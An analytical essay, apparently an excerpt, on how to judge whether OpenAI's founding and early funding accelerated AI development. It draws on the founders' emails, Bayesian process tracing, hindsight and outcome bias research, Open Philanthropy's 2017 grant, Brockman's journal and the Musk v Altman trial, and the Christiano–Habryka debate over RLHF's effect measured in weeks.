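| Main reason for founding OpenAI | What it would probably have left behind |
|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Private worry about AI before there was a plan, rules for blocking dangerous work, interest in ways to reduce the danger other than building AI |
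| Ambition | Talk of being first, quarrels over who is in charge, little interest in helping with anybody else's project |
| Commercial motive | Revenue forecasts, shares for the founders, pitches to investors |
| Distrust of Google | Complaints about Google's power, willingness to back any strong competitor whether or not it was careful |

The earliest email in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation whose editor checked every message against the originals, is dated 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided that the answer was almost definitely no. He said that if it was going to happen anyway, he would rather Google didn't get there first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging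 to the world through some kind of non-profit.

The email is nearly conclusive evidence against the commercial explanation, because someone who mainly wanted to make money would have little reason to begin by wondering whether AI could be stopped. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. The remark about Google fits distrust just as well, and an ambitious man might also tell himself that "it's going to happen anyway." Altman was writing to a possible donor who feared AI, so he had a reason to frame the idea that way whatever he felt. The same thoughts in a message to somebody with no money and no interest in the subject would be much better evidence.

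A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to give power to individuals, and safety "should be a first-class requirement". When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the plan among the court exhibits.

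This is another hoop test. If fear of AI was the reason for the lab, safety had to appear in the plan, and it does. But safety would probably have appeared in any plan that Altman sent to Musk, so passing the test is only slight evidence of fear. Another detail of the email is a straw in the wind, or weak evidence, for ambition. Altman had been preparing a letter calling for regulation, and he proposed to hold it back until the lab was under way. He might have done that out of fear, if he thought a lab would give the letter more weight, but he might also have done it because the lab was what he cared about.

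The founders' plans for limiting themselves are better evidence than their descriptions of the mission, because accepting limits means giving something up. In October, Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, he proposed that the bylaws should require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might threaten humanity, and that the researchers' contracts should refer to this requirement. People who wanted only to get ahead of Google would be less likely to propose such limits. An assessor should check whether the signed bylaws and contracts include the clause, since a promise that the founders dropped before launch would be very weak evidence.

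The best single piece of evidence for fear as a motive is a message that Musk sent Altman in November 2015, also in The Verge's list, when he was deciding how much time to take away from Tesla and SpaceX. "If I really believe that this is potentially the biggest near-term existential threat," he wrote, "then action should follow belief." He gave this reason privately, before the launch, while agreeing to something that would take up his time and money. It would be a strange thing to write if fear had played no part, so it deserves to count as a smoking gun for Musk, though not for Altman.

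### Whether the rivals really compete

The commercial explanation fits OpenAI's founding in 2015 poorly. The founders registered it as a non-profit, and its articles of incorporation rule out private gain. It also paid low salaries at first by the standards of the field. In February 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman reported that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

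But the documents don't rule it out. OpenAI (2024), defending itself against Musk, published a November 2015 email in which Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. Altman also saw no conflict between fearing AI and building businesses around it. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him telling an audience in June 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

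Distrust of Google may not be a rival explanation to fear of AI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports Musk's testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk told the court that this was the reason OpenAI exists. If so, he distrusted Google because he was afraid of AI, and evidence of his distrust is also evidence of his fear. But he was testifying in his own lawsuit more than ten years later, so his testimony is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence.

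Musk's emails from the time suggest that he was worried about more than Page's carelessness. In February 2016, he told Brockman that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared what the people who controlled AI would do with it. Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

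Nearly all the founding emails support the charge if "alarm about AI risk" includes the fear that one company could use AI to rule everyone else. The evidence is good but noticeably thinner if the phrase means only the fear of losing control of the machines, which is what most of the safety movement was warning about. An accuser who wants to blame the movement needs to use the narrower meaning and show that Musk and Altman got the fear from the movement rather than working it out for themselves.

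Ambition is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A commenter on the email compilation guesses that without the story about Page, Musk would have found another reason to think he could do better than the people already building AI. On this view, people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they would hardly have considered improving somebody else's project. The emails fit this explanation well. On 25 May, Altman concluded that nobody could stop AI and, a few lines later, proposed a Manhattan Project. By 2017 the founders were fighting over control. Musk wanted to have it "unequivocally" at the start, and Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

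An exchange from January 2016 is also slight evidence against fear as the main motive. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, had attacked OpenAI's plan to share its technology widely, using a parable in which well-meaning people send every household instructions for building an atomic bomb. Someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the link and warned him that his approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Sutskever answered in a paragraph that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". People driven mainly by fear might have spent longer on the warning, though they may have discussed it at length later.

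These documents make it very likely that the founders were ambitious, but they don't show that ambition alone would have led them to found OpenAI. The charge requires only that OpenAI would not have appeared in 2015 without fear of AI, even if fear wasn't the largest motive. If Musk would have stayed with his cars and rockets had he thought AI harmless, then his fear was a cause of OpenAI, however much he also liked the idea of beating Google. The November message about belief and action supports this for Musk. There is no evidence as strong for Altman, who might have started some sort of AI lab at Y Combinator anyway.

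More evidence about Altman's motives could exist. His pitches to other donors and to his partners at Y Combinator would show whether he talked about danger to people who weren't worried about it. A message in which either man seriously considered funding safety research at an existing lab, and explained why he rejected it, would help to distinguish fear from ambition as a motive.

### The money and the missing comparison

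The claim that OpenAI was well funded is false for its early years. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments because Musk thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't. But Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. In July 2017, Sutskever counted 600 of the specialised chips used to train AI at OpenAI, and estimated that Google's main research group had about 100,000. Six months later, Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

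OpenAI became rich after it set up a profit-making arm in 2019. By its own account, it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. So the accuser has to add a link from the small non-profit of 2015 to the large company that came later. This link is easy to believe, because the company grew out of the non-profit and Altman and Brockman were still running it. But it makes the commercial explanation relevant again, because money probably had a great deal to do with how the lab reached the frontier, though little to do with why the founders started it.

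The weakest link is the last one, that nobody else would have built a comparable lab as soon. Musk thinks OpenAI sped up the race, but he now runs a competitor and can't know any better than anyone else what would have happened if he hadn't funded it. Some facts suggest that OpenAI was hard to replace. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer to kill the lab, which it would have had less reason to do if somebody else was bound to start a similar one. Musk also says that he personally recruited Sutskever from Google. Other facts suggest the opposite. Altman already had a building and the idea of a Y Combinator lab, and most of the early money came from people other than Musk. Several of the researchers also had offers from Google, DeepMind or Facebook, so they would have kept working without OpenAI.

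All of these are weak evidence. We don't have the evidence that would matter most, which is whether other rich people or companies planned to start such a lab between 2015 and 2018, what Y Combinator would have done if Musk had said no, and what the first recruits would have done instead. Almost everyone who argues about the founding of OpenAI focuses on the founders' motives, because the emails are about those.

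An example with illustrative numbers shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an assessor gives a 95 per cent chance that the founders were afraid, 80 per cent that OpenAI would not have appeared in 2015 without the fear, 90 per cent that it then became a well-funded frontier lab, and 50 per cent that nobody else would have built one as soon. The chance that the whole chain is true is 34 per cent. Proving that the fear was necessary would raise this to 43 per cent. Proving that nobody else would have built such a lab as soon would raise it to 68 per cent, and finding a rival plan that was nearly ready would bring it close to zero. An assessor with only a week should therefore use it to look for rival plans.

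### The dispute over putting numbers on it

Political scientists disagree about whether calculations like these are worth doing. *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing* (2015), by the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman, gives the most detailed instructions for them and treats Bayesian probability as the proper foundation of process tracing.

Fairfield and Charman's main advice is to compare a claim with specific rivals, never with the bare possibility that it is false. We can estimate how likely the 25 May email would be if Altman mainly wanted to make money, but not how likely it would be if fear of AI did *not* create OpenAI, because OpenAI could have been created for too many other reasons. The rivals should also exclude one another. When two motives might have worked together, Fairfield and Charman suggest treating different mixtures as separate hypotheses,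 such as "mostly fear", "both about equally" and "mostly ambition".

They also warn against counting dependent evidence twice. If a politician tells an interviewer a story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier, the politician may have read it there. The same caution applies to Musk's quarrel with Page, which appears in a biography, newspapers and court testimony that all rely heavily on Musk.

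The authors prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit of loudness:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 2 is then about 3 decibels, a ratio of 4 is about 6, and a ratio of 0.5 is about −3. The assessor can add decibels instead of multiplying ratios, so the evidence about Tern comes to 6 decibels in favour of Ines having been the source. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. That is the difference between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation. They object to another scholar's example of a smoking gun because its ratio was only 4. By their standard, even the doubly decisive row in the table above is too weak, at about 17 decibels, and no email about the founding of OpenAI comes close.

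Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that turning qualitative evidence into numbers involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and that the full calculation may be impractical for anything beyond an illustration. They completed one in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), reworking Fairfield's earlier research on taxing the rich in unequal democracies and replacing the four tests with explicit probabilities. They described the exercise as the first of its kind.

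The arbitrariness can easily change a verdict. In the Tern example, the three ratios gave 80 per cent. Doubling each ratio would have given 97 per cent, and halving each would have given 33 per cent. Few people could explain why a shared order of steps in some code has a ratio of 4 rather than 2 or 8.

In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), the political scientist Sherry Zaks argues that advocates of Bayesian process tracing make strong claims for it without giving researchers clear enough instructions or admitting how badly an unnoticed mistake can distort an analysis. She is particularly concerned about the requirement that rival explanations be mutually exclusive, since real causes often work together.

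Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply that she has misunderstood the method. Bayes' rule follows from the basic laws of probability, so it holds whatever the hypotheses are. It can handle causes that work together as long as the researcher states the combination as a separate hypothesis. In their example of a murder with two suspects, one hypothesis is that Adam acted alone, another is that Bertrand did, and a third is that Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam committed the murder.

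Unsatisfied with the published advice, Zaks (2022) works through the murder step by step in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* to see whether that advice would equip a reasonable scholar to analyse even a case that simple.

Bennett and his colleagues seem right about the logic. Writing "both fear and ambition were necessary" as a separate hypothesis removes most of the confusion about OpenAI and requires no arithmetic. But Zaks's doubts about practice are hard to dismiss, because the answer can range from 33 to 97 per cent depending on guesses that nobody can defend. Fairfield and Charman themselves see the numbers as most useful for finding where people disagree. If one assessor gives the 25 May email a ratio of 10 for fear over ambition and another gives it 1, they can discuss whether Altman was telling Musk what he wanted to hear instead of arguing about OpenAI in general. For a published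 verdict, it is usually safer to give the direction and rough strength of each piece of evidence, with a range of ratios where a number is needed, and let readers supply their own starting odds.

Process tracing alone cannot establish that an action was net-negative, however carefully an assessor handles the numbers. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the International Institute for Environment and Development, explains that the method can show how and why a particular cause produced a particular effect, but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. An assessor who proved every link between Musk's fear and OpenAI's rise would still not know how many weeks sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result, or how much good OpenAI did.

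## Reading records made at the time

A contemporaneous record, meaning a document someone made when taking a decision, can show what people knew, expected and feared, and which alternatives they considered. It can't show what the action caused, because the effects hadn't happened yet. For example, Musk's emails are good evidence that he feared AI in 2015, but no email from that year could show whether OpenAI would bring powerful AI closer.

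Records therefore matter most for claims that an action was a bad decision or that somebody deserves blame. They also supply half of the evidence for a sign reversal by showing what people expected. They help only indirectly with the claim that the action did more harm than good. For example, a rival lab's research plan from 2016 would make one baseline more plausible than another, but labs often fail to carry out their plans.

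### Six things to check

Suppose the foundation that funded Ines produces a memo in which a member of its staff predicted that companies would have no use for her method. The foundation says this proves that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Before agreeing, an assessor should check:

- the date, because a memo from the week after the foundation approved the grant may be a justification and not the reason
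- the author, who may have made the decision or may have been guessing at a colleague's reasons
- the audience, which could be a sceptical director, the public, a friend or nobody
- the purpose, such as reaching a decision, winning support for one or protecting the writer if things went wrong
- completeness, including any replies, drafts or memos from people who disagreed
- the release, meaning who chose the documents that the assessor received, and what they stood to gain

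Few records pass every check, but a flawed one can still be useful. A memo written to win a director's approval for a grant is weak evidence of the grant's benefits but strong evidence of any drawbacks it mentions, because the writer had a reason to leave them out.

Omissions are harder to interpret. If the memo doesn't mention Tern, perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps somebody did and kept quiet. The omission is evidence only if a document of that kind would normally have covered the subject.

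### Why memory is a poor substitute

An assessor should also talk to the people who were there, who may know where the missing documents are. But even their honest accounts of what they expected are unreliable, because learning the outcome changes what people think they knew beforehand (hindsight bias).

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

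Students who read only the description gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. A Gurkha victory, which never happened, was given a 21 per cent chance by students who read only the description and 38 per cent by those who believed it had happened. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons like this, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

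Believing in an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave a lot of weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it much less. An assessor who knows how big the AI industry became is likely to notice the sentences in a 2017 file that hint at that growth, and should ask whether they stood out to readers in 2017.

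Telling people to ignore the outcome helped little. In a second experiment, 80 students answered as they thought they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed the estimates of others who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

The most important finding for grantmakers is that people tend to misremember their own predictions once they think they know the outcome. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events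 they believed had not. A grantmaker who sincerely remembers doubting a grant that failed may be making the same mistake.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again, with a moderately large average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, given the size of the successful study, but the mixed results don't justify using 10.8 points as a standard correction.

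Writing a memory down later doesn't remove the hindsight in it. Meuer (2022) found that Wikipedia articles can make an event look more foreseeable after it has happened, especially when readers want an explanation and there are many possible causes. The AI race meets both conditions. An official history or a thoughtful retrospective is therefore closer to a memory than to a record made at the time, even if its author witnessed the events.

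### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias can lead someone to judge a decision unfairly because the result was bad, even when they know exactly how likely that result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling participants the probabilities.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs, success raised the ratings by 0.7 points. The researchers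 asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but those seven showed the bias anyway.

Some students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment in which 40 students rated decisions about simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher when the gamble won. They also marked people down by about 5 points for refusing a gamble that would have won. A funder who sensibly turned down a project that later succeeded could be judged unfairly in the same way.

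These studies were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation scenario with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the patient lived and 0.68 when the patient died. Only 44 participants said results shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived. The study used a single scenario, so the size of the gap may not carry over to grants.

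It is sometimes reasonable to consider the result because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result can be evidence about information that only the decision maker had. If a foundation can't or won't produce its file on a grant that went badly wrong, an assessor has some reason to suspect that the file contained warnings. The more complete the file is, the less the result should affect the judgement, and if the file is complete, the result shouldn't affect the judgement at all.

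But reading the file won't correct both biases. In a study of how people looked back on the 2012 London Olympics, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that the perceived success of the Games and their perceived foreseeability had independent effects. A memo can correct an assessor's idea of what was foreseeable without making a disaster any less vivid. Writing down a verdict on the decision before reading about the results helps, as does giving the file to somebody who doesn't know them, though such a person would be hard to find for a grant to OpenAI.

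### What Open Philanthropy wrote about its OpenAI grant

In March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million, so the page passes the check on date. It does less well on the other checks, because the person who investigated the grant reviewed the page but didn't write it, the audience was the public, and OpenAI's staff read the text before publication. The funder also wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking on why the grant was so much larger than others in the field. The page is an official summary, so readers looking for frank internal doubts will need other records.

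OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership. As a board member, Karnofsky would oversee safety and governance work with another director and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected that close involvement with a leading lab would make safety work more respectable and give safety researchers better careers.

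Open Philanthropy also predicted that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization". It deserves credit for this prediction because, although it looks obvious now, less than a year later Musk was telling his colleagues that OpenAI was on course for certain failure.

The prediction also strengthens one of the critics' main complaints. A funder that expected OpenAI to matter so much had good reason to ask whether $30 million would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and the published case doesn't discuss this. But Open Philanthropy might have worried about it privately and left it out of a text that OpenAI was going to read. The internal memos would show whether Open Philanthropy considered the risk.

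The page also supports the complaint about personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder disclosed these relationships, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The funder also says it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit for such a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It doesn't list all the advisers or what each advised, so an assessor can't tell how much the two OpenAI researchers influenced that judgement.

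The page also contradicts two other accusations: that Open Philanthropy simply paid OpenAI to go faster, and that it endorsed OpenAI's launch proposal to spread powerful AI as widely as possible. On the first, the funder wrote that the case "hinges on" the partnership, though it also expected that money for OpenAI would probably be beneficial by itself. It therefore saw OpenAI's growth as a small bonus rather than a harm worth accepting for a board seat, and a critic can fairly object to that. On the second, the funder recorded its disagreement with the proposal and thought that keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer.

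The most serious accusations are about effects, and no document from March 2017 could confirm or refute them. Critics say the money sped up OpenAI's research, that the funder's approval made OpenAI look responsible and drew talented people there, and that the board seat achieved little. An assessor would need OpenAI's budgets, new employees' reasons for joining, and the minutes of the meetings Karnofsky attended.

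The argument about the board seat shows how easily outcome bias can affect judgments of a funder's decision. In November 2023, the board fired Altman, who got his job back within days. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats. These events are evidence about what the seat achieved, but weak evidence about whether the funder reasoned well in 2017, unless it had ignored a clear warning that the board would be powerless. Some critics nonetheless treat them as proof that buying influence over OpenAI was foolish from the start. If Altman had stayed away, many of the same people would probably have called the grant a bargain, even though the funder's reasoning would have been no different.

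### The review that nobody has found

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It said in advance that it would ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did or changed the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and whether the two organisations agreed on the main risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing danger from AI, or Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

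These are good questions, but the funder didn't say which answers would count as failure. If OpenAI had hired three safety researchers on Karnofsky's advice, a supporter could call that a concrete difference and a critic could call it trivial, and both views would be consistent with the page.

The answers don't seem to be public. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched the funder's website and the Effective Altruism Forum and found no review, and nobody who replied pointed to one. A private review may exist, and Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons not to publish criticism of an organisation on whose board Karnofsky sat.

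Magnuson also noticed that the funder's database showed no later grants to OpenAI, and inferred that the funder had not found OpenAI to be a positive force, but admitted that this was speculation. The lack of later grants is weak evidence for it. Neel Nanda replied that OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019, two years into the grant, and could then raise money elsewhere. Even a satisfied funder would therefore have had little reason to renew the grant.

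Karnofsky defended the grant in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad. But he said OpenAI had done good things and set important precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that the grant was a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a role in early decisions.

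The 2017 page shows that the funder put the argument about early influence at the centre of its case before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, so Karnofsky didn't invent it later for this defence. His comparison with a less careful company isn't on the page. It may be correct, but it is a claim about the baseline that he made knowing the results, and it needs its own evidence.

### Brockman's journal and the trial

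Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a more revealing kind of record. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit he had helped fund. The charge matters when judging OpenAI as a safety action because the founders had presented its non-profit form as a reason to trust it with a dangerous technology.

By autumn 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money, and talks with Musk about a for-profit company had broken down over his demand for control. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his private journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie".

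Better evidence that Brockman doubted the commitment would be hard to find, because he wrote the entry for himself and it reflected badly on him. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he testified the entries were deeply personal and never meant to be public. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the entry the most damaging evidence against OpenAI.

The line is weaker evidence that Brockman deceived anyone. Someone planning to lie might write it, but so might someone refusing to make a promise he might break. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) takes the second view, and says that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms and that they never agreed. In another line, which favours Musk, Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. The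 word "correctly" is hard to explain away, although Brockman was imagining a future quarrel, not confessing to something he had done.

To decide between these readings, an assessor would need to know what Brockman told Musk, and when. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes an email from September 2017 in which Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the non-profit. The judge cited both the email and the journal when she sent the case to trial. But the email came two months before the journal entry, and it was Zilis's account of Brockman's view. He may have misled her or changed his mind. A message sent after 6 November in which he promised to keep the non-profit would be much stronger evidence. Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that he testified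 at the trial that he had never made Musk such a commitment.

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI both quoted selectively. The lawyers wrote that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the longer notes that OpenAI published, Musk was asking how to turn the non-profit into something that was essentially philanthropic and also a company, which is nearly the opposite. OpenAI's version of one journal passage also stops early. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* includes the part that follows, in which Brockman considered quitting and mentioned winding down the non-profit as a "sad outcome" that might be necessary if Musk blocked the b-corp.

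Even a neutral source can misquote a record. Brockman wrote that it was "not super clear" how they would get to a b-corp. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* dropped the word "not", which made his uncertainty look like a plan. An assessor who relies on a quotation should find the original exhibit and read at least the whole entry.

The court never settled what the journal showed. In March 2025, the judge described some of the founders' emails as "highly suggestive" but refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, finding it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial in the spring of 2026 lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They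 didn't get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims.

The jury's finding was about timing, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge said that there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for it. Nobody knows whether the jury would have decided that OpenAI's leaders kept faith with the mission, so their defenders can't cite the verdict as proof that they did, and Musk can't claim that they won only because of a technicality. Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Even if he had won on every point, he would have shown only that OpenAI's leaders broke their obligations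 to a charity, and the world could still be better off for having OpenAI in it.

### Private candour and public caution

Brockman's journal is more candid than Open Philanthropy's page, but it isn't the better record for every purpose. A diary can record a passing mood or an option that the writer dropped within hours. In one entry, Brockman wrote both that he wanted Musk out and that converting to a b-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He was arguing with himself, and quoting either remark alone would misrepresent him. He was also only one of several people making the decision.

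Open Philanthropy's page is a considered statement that the organisation had to stand behind. It is good evidence of the reasons the funder was willing to defend, and excellent evidence of the personal ties, which a funder would have no reason to invent. It is poor evidence of what the staff feared. An assessor would want a private record of those fears, comparable to Brockman's journal, such as a message from Karnofsky telling a friend what might go wrong.

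Private messages rarely become public unless somebody sues. We can read many of the messages between OpenAI's founders because one of them fell out with the rest and had the money to sue. We have no comparable collection for the founding of Anthropic or for Open Philanthropy's grant. An assessor who compares these cases will find far more embarrassing private remarks from OpenAI, but this doesn't show that the people involved in the other two had fewer doubts.

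## Measuring the acceleration or harm

Determining how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF requires a measurement, which even a complete set of OpenAI's private messages couldn't provide. The most useful unit is the week, because it lets an assessor compare the effect of a research project with that of a grant or a product launch.

Nobody can directly observe by how many weeks an action accelerated AI development. People infer the number from investment, computing power and model performance, and when two well-informed people did this for ChatGPT, their estimates differed by about a factor of five.

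### Evidence that neither side supplied

Evidence of harm is independent if it doesn't come from the accuser or the accused and would exist whether or not the accusation were true.

Company accounts are a good example. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds up what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spend on buildings and equipment. The companies define that spending differently when they talk to investors, so Epoch AI took the figures from their financial filings. The companies have to file these accounts regardless of anyone's view of RLHF. A list of start-ups "inspired by ChatGPT" that a critic compiled to support an argument would fail both parts of the test.

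Only the existence of the record has to be unaffected by the charge. Its contents should depend on whether the charge is true. If they don't, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless as evidence, however independent it is.

A source's independence can also depend on the dispute. Open Philanthropy has funded Epoch AI. That funding hardly matters in a dispute about RLHF but would matter in one about Open Philanthropy's own grants.

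The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from the strongest to the weakest when somebody has done the work well.

| Evidence | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with labs that lacked the method | Whether they fell behind | The labs differ in other ways |
| Event study of investment | Whether money moved after a release by more than expected | Other things happened at the same time |
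| Ablation experiment, which removes one component and measures the loss | How much a technique improves a model | It can't show who else would have found the technique |
| Citation trail | That later researchers used the work | They may not have needed it |
| Expert estimate | An overall figure in weeks | The expert is often the accuser or the accused |

A bad comparison can be weaker evidence than a good ablation, as the Bing chatbot case below shows. But people usually start with expert estimates, because no other evidence is available within weeks.

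### How $10 billion became 16 weeks

Christiano published his defence of RLHF, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka replied in the comments, and over several exchanges they moved from measuring RLHF's impact in dollars to measuring it in weeks.

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, because he saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

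Christiano found this unreasonable. He argued that language models had improved a great deal since 2020, but few people noticed until OpenAI offered one through a free, simple chat window. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

Christiano then asked how much money Habryka thought was going into AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 per cent of that total, and Christiano said he could probably accept an effect of that size.

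He then guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected each dollar of the extra investment to speed up AI three to five times as much as other money in the field, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. He also allowed for the unlikely case that ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race, and expected the extra investment to attract more.

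His multiplier explains much of the gap. Applying it to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, and the race effects have to account for the rest. The two men also disagreed about replaceability, which affects every other number. GPT-4 came out about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the surge of investment forward by only those fifteen weeks. It would have brought AGI forward by less, because chips and algorithms were improving in the meantime. But OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later, or with less publicity, if ChatGPT hadn't been such a success.

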